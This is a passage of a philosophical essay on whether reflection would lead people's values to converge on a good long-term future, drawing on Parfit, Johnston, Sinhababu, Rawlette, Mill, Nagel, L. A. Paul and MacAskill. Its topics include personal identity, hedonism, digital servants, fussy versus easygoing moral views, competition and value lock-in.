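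Mark Johnston (1997) takes the complaint furthest in "Human Concerns Without Superlative Selves". He thinks that ordinary concern for ourselves and our friends never depended on a deep self, so learning that there isn't one gives us no reason to abandon that concern. He accepts that if Omar divided, it would be reasonable for Omar to care about Lefty and Righty much as he now cares about himself. But Johnston regards this as an extension of self-concern to a bizarre case, which tells us little about the usual one.

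Johnston also thinks that one way of arguing for Parfit's conclusion proves too much. It goes like this:

1. Ruth's identity over time just consists in certain continuities.
2. Those continuities don't matter much in themselves.
3. So her identity doesn't matter much.

If physicalism is true, pain just consists in the movements of particles, and no particle's movement matters in itself. By the same reasoning, neither pain nor anything else would matter. Johnston thinks it is more sensible to say that the movements matter because together they make up something that matters.

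Parfit replied that he had a narrower kind of case in mind. In his example, you know that there are several trees on a hill, and then learn that such a group of trees is called a copse. You have learned something about the word but nothing new about the hill. He thinks that once we know all about the continuities, "that will be me" also adds only a description, and a mere description can't be what matters. Someone who learns that particles are making a person suffer has learned much more than how to use a word. Parfit and Johnston disagree about which of these examples "that will be me" more closely resembles.

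Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, offers newer arguments meant to avoid this dispute. He argues that on almost any account of what happens when a person divides, including some that philosophers designed to avoid the problem, whether two stages belong to the same person depends on facts about something else, as it does on Righty in Omar's case. He concludes that personal identity isn't morally important, because nothing morally important could depend on outside facts in that way. He reaches the same conclusion about people who are psychologically like us but live for an extremely long time, as Ruth and Omar would if they reflected for long enough. He also argues that division makes identity indeterminate in a way that goes beyond ordinary vagueness.

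Suppose we can either save a child or let her die and create a second child, who will enjoy the same good years the first would have had. Many people think saving the first child is much better. Kowalczyk's arguments count against this view if the two options differ only in how the same total well-being is divided between lives.

However, he thinks they show at most that how good an outcome is can't depend on how stages are grouped into lives. It may still depend on other relations between the stages, such as how equal they are. Ruth can therefore still be partial, since she can favour the stages closely connected to her present one without asking whether they belong to the same person.

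Johnston has more recently challenged ordinary morality in another way. He asks why we give moral status to persons but not to the long stretches of a person's life that seem intrinsically just like persons. Kowalczyk sympathises with this challenge but thinks it relies on a doubtful account of what is intrinsic and too simple a link between value and metaphysics.

### Monks, donors and philosophers

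If giving up belief in a lasting self makes people less attached to their own futures, we might expect to see this in Buddhists. According to one Buddhist text that Parfit quotes, there is no individual who acts, only "a conventional name given to a set of elements". In "Death and the Self" (2018), Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues tested the idea by comparing monastic Tibetan Buddhists with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese, Hindus and Westerners. They asked people about the continuity of the self, their fear of death, and whether they would give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer.

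The monastics denied the continuity of the self especially strongly. The researchers had predicted that they would also fear death less and be more generous. Instead, the monastics feared death significantly more than any other group and were the least willing to give up some of their own life for another person.

This result is evidence against the view that people become selfless as soon as they accept the right theory. But the groups differed in many ways besides their beliefs about the self, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those beliefs. People who think hard about death may be more likely to become monks, or thinking about death so often may make people fear it more. The monastics may also have accepted the doctrine without fully absorbing it. Adams points out that Buddhists promise release from craving only through long moral and spiritual discipline, not through philosophical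 reflection alone.

Parfit's experience was similar. He said he was convinced of reductionism at a reflective level but would probably always have doubts at some other level. If he were about to press the teletransporter's button, he might lose his nerve and pay more for a spaceship, just as he felt afraid at the top of a skyscraper even though he knew he was safe. Thinking hard about the arguments could suppress his concern for his future for a while, but it soon returned.

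A thousand years of reflection might make people care less about personal identity and feel calmer about death, but it isn't clear that they would be reasoning any better. Someone who practises until she no longer fears death may have come to understand something true, or she may just have trained herself not to feel afraid.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In four studies for "Selfless giving", Daniel Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Nichols (2013) measured, and also tried to change, how far participants expected a person's defining features, such as beliefs, values and life goals, to persist over time. People who anticipated more change gave more to others. Three of the studies involved decisions about real donations to charity, and the fourth involved hypothetical choices about sharing with loved ones.

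These participants hadn't become reductionists, though. They expected to be less *connected* to their future selves, which someone who believes in souls could expect too. In the table's terms, they are most like a Ruth who has moved her concern to Relation R and then discounts her older self more heavily. Compared with her older self, a stranger then counts for more, but so does Ruth today, who could spend the money on dinner. Whether feeling less connected to the future makes people generous or merely impatient probably depends on which options they have.

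Philosophers who have thought about teletransportation don't agree about it either. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 40% of those who answered said a person who went through the machine would die, and 35% said she would survive. In the 2009 survey, which covered a somewhat different group, 36% chose survival and 31% chose death. When the 2020 survey asked about replacing a brain with a digital copy, 54% of respondents counted it as death and 27% as survival.

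These answers don't show how much the respondents care about identity. Someone who answers "death" may agree with Parfit that this kind of death is nothing to fear, and someone who answers "survival" may think that surviving is all that matters. None of the respondents has had to decide whether to use a real machine, either.

### Life with copies

With advanced technology, people might have to decide whether to keep caring about personal identity. If minds could divide, merge and copy themselves, living that way might weaken people's concern for identity more than philosophy has.

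Much of what we do assumes that each past and each future belongs to one person. Parfit asks whether, if a thief with a twenty-year sentence divides, each of the resulting people should serve twenty years or ten. Similar questions would arise about marriages, debts and votes. Adams thinks such cases give us little reason to change our attitudes now. But he accepts that if people often divided and merged, it might stop making sense to regard pasts and futures as ours in the way we do. He adds that those who value our present way of life have a reason to prevent this. People who still care about identity might therefore ban the technology for dividing and merging, even though using it would have changed their minds.

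If nobody bans minds from copying themselves, selection may shape attitudes to personal identity more than reflection does. Evolution would have favoured special concern for one's own future whether or not it was justified, and minds that could copy themselves would face similar selection.

Suppose that 1% of the population eagerly make copies of themselves and look after them, and so have three successors each in every generation, while the rest have two. The eager copiers would be a majority after twelve generations and more than 99% of the population after twenty-five.

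This process would favour people who care about whoever is most like them, which is roughly what Ruth does when she moves her concern to Relation R. People who care about identity in the strict sense would do worse, because someone who refuses to make copies on the grounds that none of them would be *her* leaves fewer successors than someone who doesn't mind. Impartial people would also do worse if they spent their resources on strangers. The result could be a population that had stopped caring about personal identity but was still intensely partial, with each family of copies wanting the galaxy for itself.

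Selection could also work the other way. If somebody else owned the machines the copies ran on, the owner might prefer to run minds that did a day's work and didn't object to being deleted in the evening. Such minds would care little about their own futures, but only because the owner had picked them for it, and they might care just as little about anyone else's future.

Merging is harder to predict. If Ruth and Omar became one mind, it would have memories and aims from both of them. Their disagreement about the happiness machines would become an internal conflict, which the merged mind would have to settle before it could act on the question. But people with sharply opposed values have the most to lose by merging, so they may be the least willing to try it.

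## Can many kinds of people have the best experiences?

Even if reflection leaves people caring about their own futures as much as they do now, the future might still go well if what is best for each person is also best overall. Forethought compares this to a ship whose crew don't care about the island they are sailing to. They will still reach it if their wages depend on doing their jobs and those jobs take the ship there.

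Humanity grew rich in a similar way. Hardly anyone set out to make that happen, but most people wanted more for themselves and their families, and two people who trade can both end up with more. Adam Smith observed that the baker supplies our bread for his own benefit, not out of kindness. If everyone could have the best experiences, and anyone who had them could tell how good they were, people who only wanted better experiences for themselves might likewise produce a near-best world, even if nobody cared about the good de dicto.

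### From private bliss to a near-best world

The argument combines a view about what makes a future valuable with a view about how we know what is good:

1. The value of a future is the total welfare of everyone in it.
2. Welfare consists of good experiences, and their goodness is a quality that we are directly aware of when we have them.
3. Being aware of this quality inclines us to believe that the experience is good.
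4. So people who try many experiences, looking for what is best for them, will end up seeking the same kinds.
5. If they can all have those experiences, their search will produce nearly as much value as possible.

Omar, who isn't a hedonist, would reject step 2. Others would reject step 1. A forest might have value without being good for anybody, and some egalitarians think that making well-off people better off can make the world worse by increasing inequality.

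The view of goodness in steps 2 and 3 is called "meta-ethical hedonism". Forethought sees some merit in both this view and step 1, but thinks nobody should be at all confident of either. Pain is the best example in the view's favour. It is hard to imagine being in agony without believing you are, or believing you are when you aren't. If goodness is like that, anyone who came across the best experience in the universe would find its goodness hard to miss.

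### Looking inward

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu begins *The epistemic argument for hedonism* by attacking nearly all other moral beliefs. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Odysseus's son hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem presents this as part of a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks history is full of moral disagreements this deep. When people disagree about a moral fact, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. He concludes that the methods that produced most of these beliefs are unreliable, and that we should give up any moral belief without better support.

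Sinhababu thinks the belief that pleasure is good has better support, because we can check it by introspection. When you look at a lemon and attend to your experience, you can tell that the yellow is bright. When you enjoy something, you can tell in the same way that the experience is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something nice, and the doubt goes away. He argues that anyone else who had exactly his pleasure would also be having a good experience, just as anyone who had exactly his experience of yellow would be having a bright one.

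In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, a summary of her book *The Feeling of Value*, Rawlette holds that intrinsic goodness is by definition this felt quality. She imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist finds two more that she can describe only as "good" and "bad".

Rawlette also offers evidence that the badness of pain is a feeling in its own right. People who have taken morphine or had a lobotomy can feel the sensations of an injury without those sensations feeling bad. Anti-realists say that these people have merely lost the urge to avoid the sensations. Rawlette replies that avoidance can't be what makes pain bad, because people can pull away by reflex without feeling any pain, and newborns feel pain without being able to plan how to avoid it.

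She thinks good and bad feelings also motivate us directly. Her best example is Paul Brand's work with leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. Brand developed gloves and socks with sensors that signalled when a patient was damaging a finger or toe, but the patients carried on anyway. When he made the signal painful, they preferred to switch the system off.

This supports the idea that feelings move people in a way that information doesn't. But the patients who switched off the system avoided pain by leaving their fingers unprotected. That is some evidence against the view that people will find what is best for them by following how things feel.

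### Could a feeling mislead everyone?

Carlsmith thinks casual scorn for pleasure is foolish, but doubts that introspection can reveal pleasure's value. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can agree that pleasure feels good and that we can't be wrong about how it feels. She denies only that it *is* good, in the sense of giving anyone a reason to promote it. If such goodness is beyond the natural world, we learn only about a feeling by being directly aware of it, not about whether it is good. Brightness is part of how yellow looks, but the two sides disagree about whether goodness is part of how pleasure feels.

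Rawlette can answer that goodness simply is the feeling. Carlsmith thinks that her argument then rests entirely on this definition, and that direct awareness of pleasure does little to help us assess it. Omar could adopt the definition without changing his mind about anything that matters to him. He would say that the happiness machines are full of "goodness" but that he would still rather have a galaxy with friends in it.

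However, people will converge on an experience if they all become convinced that it is good, even if it isn't. A drug might give hardly any pleasure but leave everyone who takes it certain that it is the best possible experience. Explorers would then converge on the drug, and the galaxy would fill with people who barely enjoyed themselves. Addiction may already work a little like this, when someone becomes sure that only the next dose matters.

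Sinhababu points out that we still trust vision, though it also misleads us in bad conditions. But we can check what we see by touching the object or asking someone standing elsewhere. We can't check an experience on the drug in the same way, because the only other witnesses have taken it too.

Someone can also have a good experience without believing that it is good. Two people may enjoy the same sexual pleasure, but one may think it is bad because she feels guilty about sex. On Sinhababu's account, introspection inclines her to think the pleasure is good, but her guilt is stronger. This explains the disagreement without faulting introspection, but it weakens step 4, because people won't converge if guilt, disgust or religious loyalty can overpower introspection.

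Even without feeling guilty, Omar could spend a week as a happiness machine, agree that nothing had ever felt better, and still think a whole life of it would be a waste. He can learn by introspection that the week was good, but not that friendship is worthless. Sinhababu also needs the sceptical half of his argument to change Omar's mind about friendship. Sinhababu expects hedonism to keep feeling wrong even to people who accept it, just as an optical illusion looks the same after you learn how it works.

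Some people would refuse to try the experience. Carlsmith imagines Phoebe, a physicist who signs a notarised statement that nobody may put her in an experience machine and hangs it on her front door. Forethought accepts that even if hedonism is true, people might prefer not to turn themselves into machines for producing good experiences, and that this preference might be reasonable.

### Who has tried both?

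In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill says that to settle which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to, that pleasure is more desirable. If these competent judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill was confident that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that a fool who thinks otherwise knows only his own side of the question.

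The test works fairly well for music and wine. But Mill also says it is better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and no human has experienced life as a pig. Socrates knows what eating is like for a human, but a pig's pleasure in rooting for acorns may be quite different.

Finding judges for new kinds of mind would be even harder. If engineers designed a being whose bliss was unlike anything humans feel, Ruth and the being would each know only their own kind of pleasure. A third mind that tried both would have the same trouble that Sobel's adviser has with first kisses, and might hear a human love song much as an adult hears a nursery rhyme.

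Mill knew that some people try both kinds of pleasure and settle for the lower one. He thought they had lost their capacity for the higher kind, which fades easily without use. He may be right about people who give up poetry, but this explanation lets either side dismiss any testimony it dislikes. If Mei spent a year as a happiness machine and recommended it, Omar could say she had lost her capacity for friendship. If she came back unimpressed, Ruth could say she had never fully acquired the capacity for bliss.

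A series of judges might do better, because each would only have to compare two similar lives. Ruth could change herself slightly, compare her new pleasures with her old ones, and then change again. After a thousand changes she might be enjoying the alien bliss, having preferred the new pleasures at every stage.

But each change also alters the judge. If all the judges detect the same quality, as Sinhababu would expect, the relay should lead to better experiences. If each judge only reports her latest tastes, the relay could lead almost anywhere, like the random walk through moral views. Even judges who were right every time would stop at the first form that no small change could improve. A creature halfway between a human and a bat might be bad at both reading and flying, in which case the judges would reject it and the relay would never reach the bat.

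### The bat and the vampire

In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Nagel considers bats, which find their way by echolocation, a sense unlike any of ours. You can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in your mouth. That tells you what it would be like for *you* to behave like a bat, but Nagel wants to know what it is like for the bat.

A bat can't grasp what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat, and Forethought suggests that the best experiences may be just as far beyond us. If so, most people couldn't have them and still be themselves. Ruth could create a being that had them, but only that being would benefit.

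The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a different barrier in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul asks you to imagine that you could become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they tell you that it's wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. Paul calls such an experience transformative because it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and changes what you care about. You can't work out beforehand how good it would be for you, and your friends' enthusiasm may only reflect how becoming vampires changed what they care about.

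These barriers don't always occur together. Someone who has never tasted durian can't know what she is missing, but she can try it and still be herself. Even if Ruth knew that an alien's bliss was the best thing in the universe, she might not survive becoming the alien.

If Rawlette is right that all good experiences share a single quality, it is easier to value an unfamiliar experience beforehand. Ruth would already know the quality that makes the alien's experience good, and would only have to learn how much of it there is. Rawlette cites research by Michel Cabanac and others, in which people rated various pleasures and displeasures on a common scale and then tended to choose whatever gave them the highest total.

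This helps only those who have felt the quality before. In her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008, written as Sharon Hewitt), Rawlette says that nobody could convey it to a being who had never felt it, just as we can't convey colour to someone blind from birth. Sinhababu doesn't believe that pleasures are good in fundamentally different ways, but he allows that they might be. If they are, Ruth could learn little about the alien's pleasures from her own, and it's unclear how anyone could use introspection to weigh the value of one kind against another.

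Paul suggests that we can choose a transformative experience for the sake of discovering what it is like. Some people want to make such discoveries and others don't, so even if everyone who chose these experiences came to agree, the people who declined them might not.

### Four cases

Suppose that each unit of resources produces 100 units of welfare if it goes into the best experiences, and 1 if it goes into the best that an ordinary human can have. Assume for now that welfare is all that matters, and that Ruth can spend any amount on her own experiences without waste. What her galaxy yields then depends on what she can experience and whom she cares about:

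| | Ruth can have the best experiences | Only another kind of being can have them |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth is self-interested** | She has them herself: 100 per unit | She settles for the best human experiences: 1 per unit |
| **Ruth is impartial** | She has them or gives them to others: 100 per unit | She creates beings who can have them: up to 100 per unit |

If Ruth can have the best experiences, her selfishness doesn't reduce the total, and the comparison with wealth holds. If she can't, a selfish Ruth gets only 1% of what the galaxy could yield.

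An impartial Ruth who can't have the best experiences could do much better by creating beings that can, but only if she knows which beings to create. If she had to guess among ten designs, one yielding 100 per unit and the rest yielding 1, she would get about 11 per unit on average. She could build a few of each and ask them what they feel, but a being designed to report bliss might do so without feeling any.

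In a world of selfish people, some might be able to have the best experiences while others couldn't. With these numbers, the future would be mostly great only if the people who could have them owned about half of all resources. The barriers would matter much less if the best human experiences yielded 60 per unit, because people limited to those would still get more than half of the possible value. But Forethought thinks the vast majority of experiences yield less than half of that value.

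### An egoist who would accept a replacement

Forethought mentions two reasons to hope that selfish people could get past the first barrier. Personal identity may be so fluid or indeterminate that a very wide variety of people could have the best experiences. People may also stop caring about identity after reflecting, as Parfit partly did.

Imagine that Ruth could become the alien, keeping only a few of her memories, traits and plans. If she insists on surviving in the strict sense and thinks she wouldn't, she will refuse. If she cares about a future person in proportion to how closely connected they are to her, she will accept as long as she keeps more than 1% of the connections, because the alien's life would be a hundred times as good. With 5%, she values becoming the alien at 5 and staying human at 1. (This assumes that she knows how good the alien's life would be, which is what Paul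 doubts.)

A more unusual egoist cares about neither identity nor connectedness. She only wants whoever lives in her place to have the best possible experiences, so she would let a complete stranger replace her if the stranger could enjoy her galaxy more. She would use the galaxy much as an impartial person would.

But if it doesn't matter to her that her replacement is somebody else, she seems to have no reason to care more about her replacement than about her neighbour. So she will probably end up caring about both or neither. Someone could care about her replacement but not her neighbour, just as a landowner can want her estate to flourish under whoever inherits it, but there is no obvious reason for reflection to leave people with that view.

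### Extra lives and miserable servants

Suppose everybody can have the best experiences, recognises them and seeks them out, and eight billion people (or their replacements) are as happy as anyone can be. If the available resources could have supported eight trillion such lives, the future would contain only a thousandth of the welfare it could have.

The table leaves out this problem because it is based on the assumption that Ruth can use a whole galaxy herself. Perhaps she could, by living for billions of years or growing into an enormous mind. But if one being can have only so much bliss, most of the galaxy will do good only if it goes to others, and self-interest gives Ruth no reason to create others for their own sake. She might have children because she enjoys their company, or create an audience because she likes applause, but she would stop once she had as much company or applause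 as she wanted.

The comparison with wealth fails here. The baker feeds his customers because they give him something in return, but people who don't exist can't offer anything for being created or complain if nobody creates them.

Self-interest also gives Ruth no reason to avoid creating beings who are useful to her but miserable. Forethought's example is digital servants. If each servant adds 0.01 to Ruth's welfare and has a life worth −5, every new one makes her slightly better off but lowers total welfare by 4.99. She has a selfish reason to keep making more, however many already exist.

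If happy servants worked just as well and cost no more, an owner with a little sympathy would choose them. But Brand's patients ignored warnings that didn't hurt. If servants also took more care when their mistakes were painful, an owner who cared only about her own experiences would choose servants who could suffer.

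## If values converged, would the future be mostly good?

People who cared about everyone wouldn't create servants who could suffer. Suppose that after a thousand years of reflection, Ruth, Omar and most other people with power agree about servants, the happiness machines and how many people there should be. They could still have agreed on the wrong thing, or on something almost right that misses most of the value. They might not want to act on what they agreed, or they might find that earlier generations had left them little to decide.

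### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Values could converge without anyone being persuaded by argument. For example, a thousand communities might settle a thousand planets, each with its own idea of a good life. If one community thought founding more settlements was the best thing anybody could do, its descendants might own most of the galaxy a few centuries later. The other communities might then copy its values because it had been so successful, until everyone sincerely agreed.

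Forethought suggests that part of the modern trend towards liberal values may have a similar cause. Societies with egalitarian views may do better economically once they have industrialised, so those views spread. If so, the trend could stop when automation leaves human labour with no economic value.

People can also share the right values but act on false factual beliefs. Everyone might agree that suffering matters but wrongly believe that digital servants can't suffer. The servants' owners would find this belief convenient, and MacAskill worries that AI advisers with biased training could encourage it. Some false beliefs may even spread so well that most people who consider them adopt them and stop looking for reasons to doubt them.

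This kind of failure is hard to notice from the inside, because people tend to approve of whatever process gave them their values. MacAskill quotes Douglas Hofstadter's description of friends watching the sun set over the sea. Each sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, and may feel lucky to be standing there. The settlers would likewise feel lucky to have ended up with the values they have.

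The philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds it tricky to hold both that convergence is unlikely and that somebody will probably lock in a set of values, since lock-in might leave everyone with the same values. He suggests reserving the word "convergence" for agreement that people reach by broadly rational processes. This seems sensible, and it excludes the settlers. But it also means that if we found a galaxy full of people who agree, we would need to know how they came to agree before we could say that their values had converged.

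On a realist view, the settlers are wrong if founding settlements isn't what matters. On a sophisticated subjectivist view, their values could be accurate by the standard of their own idealised selves but not by that of Omar's idealised self, and no further fact would make one standard the correct one.

Omar also can't take reassurance from the settlers' contentment. As MacAskill points out, future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they were delighted with mediocre circumstances. Omar needs a reason to think that whatever shapes the settlers' values resembles his own reflection, and competition to found the most settlements doesn't. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse calls optimism based on such a resemblance coherent, though he thinks it may be harder to defend than it looks.

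### How precise would the agreement have to be?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, the essay before *Convergence and Compromise* in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even if people agreed on something close to the truth, it might not be close enough for the future to be mostly good.

"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Even this society, which sounds about as good as things could get, could have flaws that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. They might leave billions of galaxies empty that could have held flourishing lives, or ban the most valuable experiences, as most governments now ban most recreational drugs. They might also own digital minds that should be free, or give votes to so many digital minds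 that human values disappear. Often no choice is safe, because what one moral view recommends is a catastrophe according to another.

Small flaws do the most damage if the value of a future is the *product* of several factors, such as how happy, free and varied its people are. If there are ten factors and people get each one 90% right, the future has 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its potential value, which is too little to count as mostly great. To reach 50%, they would need to get every factor about 93% right. If they scored zero on any factor, the future would have no value, however well they did on the other nine.

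The essay models the value of a future that nobody is steering towards the best outcome as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future, only about 1.5% of futures are mostly great.

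These results depend on multiplying the factors. If we averaged them instead, ten factors at 90% would give a future worth 90%. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying by arguing that a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, as could a world of varied, happy drones designed to serve. They add that a life that is wonderful apart from severe depression may be much closer in value to an average life than to the best lives.

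These examples are convincing about large failures, but they don't show that many small shortfalls add up to a disaster. Someone who is slightly tired, slightly short of money and slightly less than ideal in eight other ways seems to have a life more than a third as good as a great one.

The factors may not be independent either, since a society careful enough to get most of them right will probably take care over the rest. If all five factors in the essay's model always had the same value, about 13% of futures would be mostly great instead of 1.5%. Convergence on a nearly correct view would presumably link the factors, because people would be trying to get all of them right. But people could also converge on a mistake, such as a false view about digital minds, and then no dissenting group would treat those minds better.

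The other argument for a narrow target is that the best uses of resources may be far better than nearly all the others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade. They also mention a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's memories of intensity are a rough guide to value, and the survey covers only experiences humans have already had.

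### Which moral views are less demanding?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great, and "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range. Total utilitarianism is fussy. On this view, twice as many equally happy galaxies are twice as good, and about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. For the future to be mostly great by this standard, people would have to use most of the available resources in almost exactly the best way.

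Many people will find this absurd, and MacAskill partly agrees. In Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online discussion, MacAskill considers a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times the size. If value is proportional to size, the gamble has twice the expected value (0.1 × 20 = 2), but choosing it seems wrong to him.

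If value has a ceiling, common-sense utopia might already achieve most of the value possible, which would avoid this result. But *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most views with a ceiling are fussy too.

Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost straight, so in practice twice as many galaxies full of happy people would again add about twice as much value.

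Suppose instead that the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds. We then have to decide how to combine good things with bad ones. For illustration, let *x* star systems full of good things be worth 1 − (½)^*x*. One happy star system is then worth 0.5, and no number of them is worth more than 1. Let bad things count against a future in the same way. Now imagine a civilisation spread over 10²² stars, all of them wonderful except for two that are full of misery:

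- If we value the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the good is worth almost exactly 1 and the bad costs 0.75. The future is worth 0.25, which is less than a single happy star system with no misery anywhere.
- If we subtract the bad from the good first and then apply the ceiling, the two miserable stars make no noticeable difference, and the future is worth almost exactly 1.

The first method is fussy because a mostly great future would need to be almost free of bad things. The second is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some number of happy galaxies, so that the future is no better or worse than extinction. Adding one happy star system would then make the future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are few and not very plausible.

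Their survey covers only views that assign a number to every future. Many people care mainly that they and their friends live well and that the rest of the future isn't appalling. MacAskill grants that such people may not need others to share their values, though he thinks his readers are unlikely to be among them. In Tremlett's symposium, Lukas Gloor says that common-sense utopia appeals to him because existing people could carry on with their lives, and many of them have goals that need few resources.

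Mogensen questions whether it matters if value is proportional to resources. Even if value levels off as resources grow, it could level off high enough to allow futures many orders of magnitude better than the one we are heading for. He thinks the key question is whether such futures are possible. This seems right, and Moorhouse and MacAskill also treat a very high upper limit on value as no limit in practice. Whether common-sense utopia would be mostly great therefore depends on how far below the limit it falls, and people's intuitions about that differ enormously.

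Someone could spread her confidence over several views. In one of the essay's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two views and 0.0001 on a third. If she finds all three equally likely, and assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on each, the average is about 0.53, so she might call common-sense utopia mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more plausible that the difference is larger on the third view, which would then largely determine the answer. They admit that such comparisons are "very thorny".

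Even if the fussy views are right, a future that achieves a hundred-thousandth of what was possible needn't be bleak, as Moorhouse notes in the discussion thread. It could contain far more joy and freedom than there has ever been.

### Would people act on the truth?

Suppose realism is true and reflection would lead people to exactly the right view. Forethought expects that view to strike most people as very weird or even alien. If the truth about value doesn't depend on what anyone wants, nothing guarantees that it is close to what people want. For example, the best possible future might consist of countless tiny, identical minds, each enjoying a single second of an experience no human has had.

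If internalists are right, believing this would necessarily give Omar some motivation to bring it about, so he may prefer not to find out. He can't deliberately avoid a conclusion he doesn't suspect, but he might notice where an argument is leading or see how it has changed other people. If Mei went to a seminar as a devoted cellist and came back wanting to replace all music with tiny minds, Omar might decide to skip it. A whole society could close the seminar. The people who did attend would want to act on what they learned, but they might be few, and they might still care more about music.

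If externalists are right, Omar doesn't need to avoid the seminar. He can follow every step, agree that the tiny minds would be best, and still go home to his friends. Likewise, everybody could come to hold the correct view without changing how they act.

A realist may doubt that the moral truth is so alien. If people can recognise moral truths at all, their considered judgements must be some guide to them, so the truth shouldn't contradict those judgements everywhere. Surprises are more likely about things our judgements were never tested on, such as digital minds and distant galaxies. Omar might be much less bothered by tiny minds in a galaxy he will never visit than by tiny minds in his home town.

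Even so, many people might never start reflecting, or might ignore the results. In Forethought's example, Omar is buying his partner a birthday present, but he may suspect that his reflective self would spend the money on a stranger instead. That self wouldn't have learned anything new about the present, such as that his partner would hate it. Most people in Omar's position would buy the present anyway.

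Forethought thinks most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good de dicto confused, assume that their own views would hardly change, or regard their reflective self as an unpleasant stranger. Hearing the reflective self explain its reasoning might help, but an argument that would persuade Omar after a million years, with a much better mind, may not persuade him in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

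Other people would reflect, but only within limits they had set in advance. An environmentalist might ask her AI advisers how best to protect nature but never ask whether nature has value in itself. Politicians similarly choose advisers to help them carry out their worldview, rather than to give them reasons to abandon it.

This is the conservative strategy for reflection that Gloor describes. But if Omar tells his adviser to assume that friendship matters for its own sake, and he is wrong, no amount of further thought will correct him. And if Ruth sets the same kind of limit around hedonism, they can reflect for as long as they like without ever agreeing.

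### When nobody chooses

Even if people agree on the right view and want to act on it, competition may determine what happens instead. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", one that competition produces and that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand.

His main example is the spread of farming. Farming produces more calories than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farmers multiplied and could defeat their neighbours in war. On one popular account, most of them also had worse lives, with more disease and eventually slavery. Each step may have made sense to the people who took it, but hardly anyone would have chosen the result. Assadi admits that we have no memoirs from the period and offers the account only as plausible.

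Something similar could happen to digital minds, which would be easy to copy and edit. Assadi mentions Nick Bostrom's worry that such minds might lose the capacity for conscious experience if it didn't help them do their jobs. Space settlement could also favour whoever cares least about goals other than spreading. Those who arrive first may keep what they claim, so people who stop to make one planet beautiful could lose the chance to claim the next one.

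People have mostly become richer over the last two centuries, which Assadi attributes to economies growing faster than populations. He doubts that this can continue for ever, because the laws of nature limit how efficiently anyone can grow food or run a computer, while digital populations could grow very fast.

Convergence should help a great deal here. Two companies that both want a galaxy of joyful minds have good reason to agree not to replace those minds with joyless ones that work harder. But WAM-convergence covers only *most* people with power. Suppose a minority with 1% of all resources doesn't share the agreed values, and its share grows by 5% a year relative to everyone else's. It would own half of everything after about 94 years. The majority could prevent this with a world government or another form of strong coordination, but whoever ran it would have the power to impose their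 mistakes on everyone.

The minds that won such a competition would probably approve of the outcome, so Assadi asks what people would have chosen beforehand. He leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad. Such a future could even end in complete agreement, as happened among the settlers.

### When earlier people have already chosen

Agreement might also come too late. If Ruth and Omar need a thousand years to agree, the galaxies may already have been allocated in year 40, first come, first served. MacAskill thinks that space settlement could begin within decades of a breakthrough in AI, and that the first settlers might capture nearly all the resources anyone will ever have.

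People have always tried to bind their descendants, and have mostly failed because rulers died, successors had other ideas, and new technology or foreign armies upset their plans. MacAskill argues that several of these obstacles could disappear. Rulers might stop ageing, AI-run institutions might carry out their founders' instructions indefinitely, and parents might be able to design their children's values. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot.

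The first people with this power might use it before they had reflected much, perhaps because they distrusted what their descendants would conclude. In that case, it would hardly matter what everyone would have agreed on after a thousand years of reflection.

Mogensen asks how far the case for improving the future depends on such lock-in happening soon. Extinction is permanent, but without lock-in any improvement in a society's values might fade over the centuries. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill answers with a guess that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He also expects most of our long-term influence to come from affecting some later moment of lock-in. Mogensen's gut reaction is that extinction is at least as likely, though he says he hasn't thought about it much.

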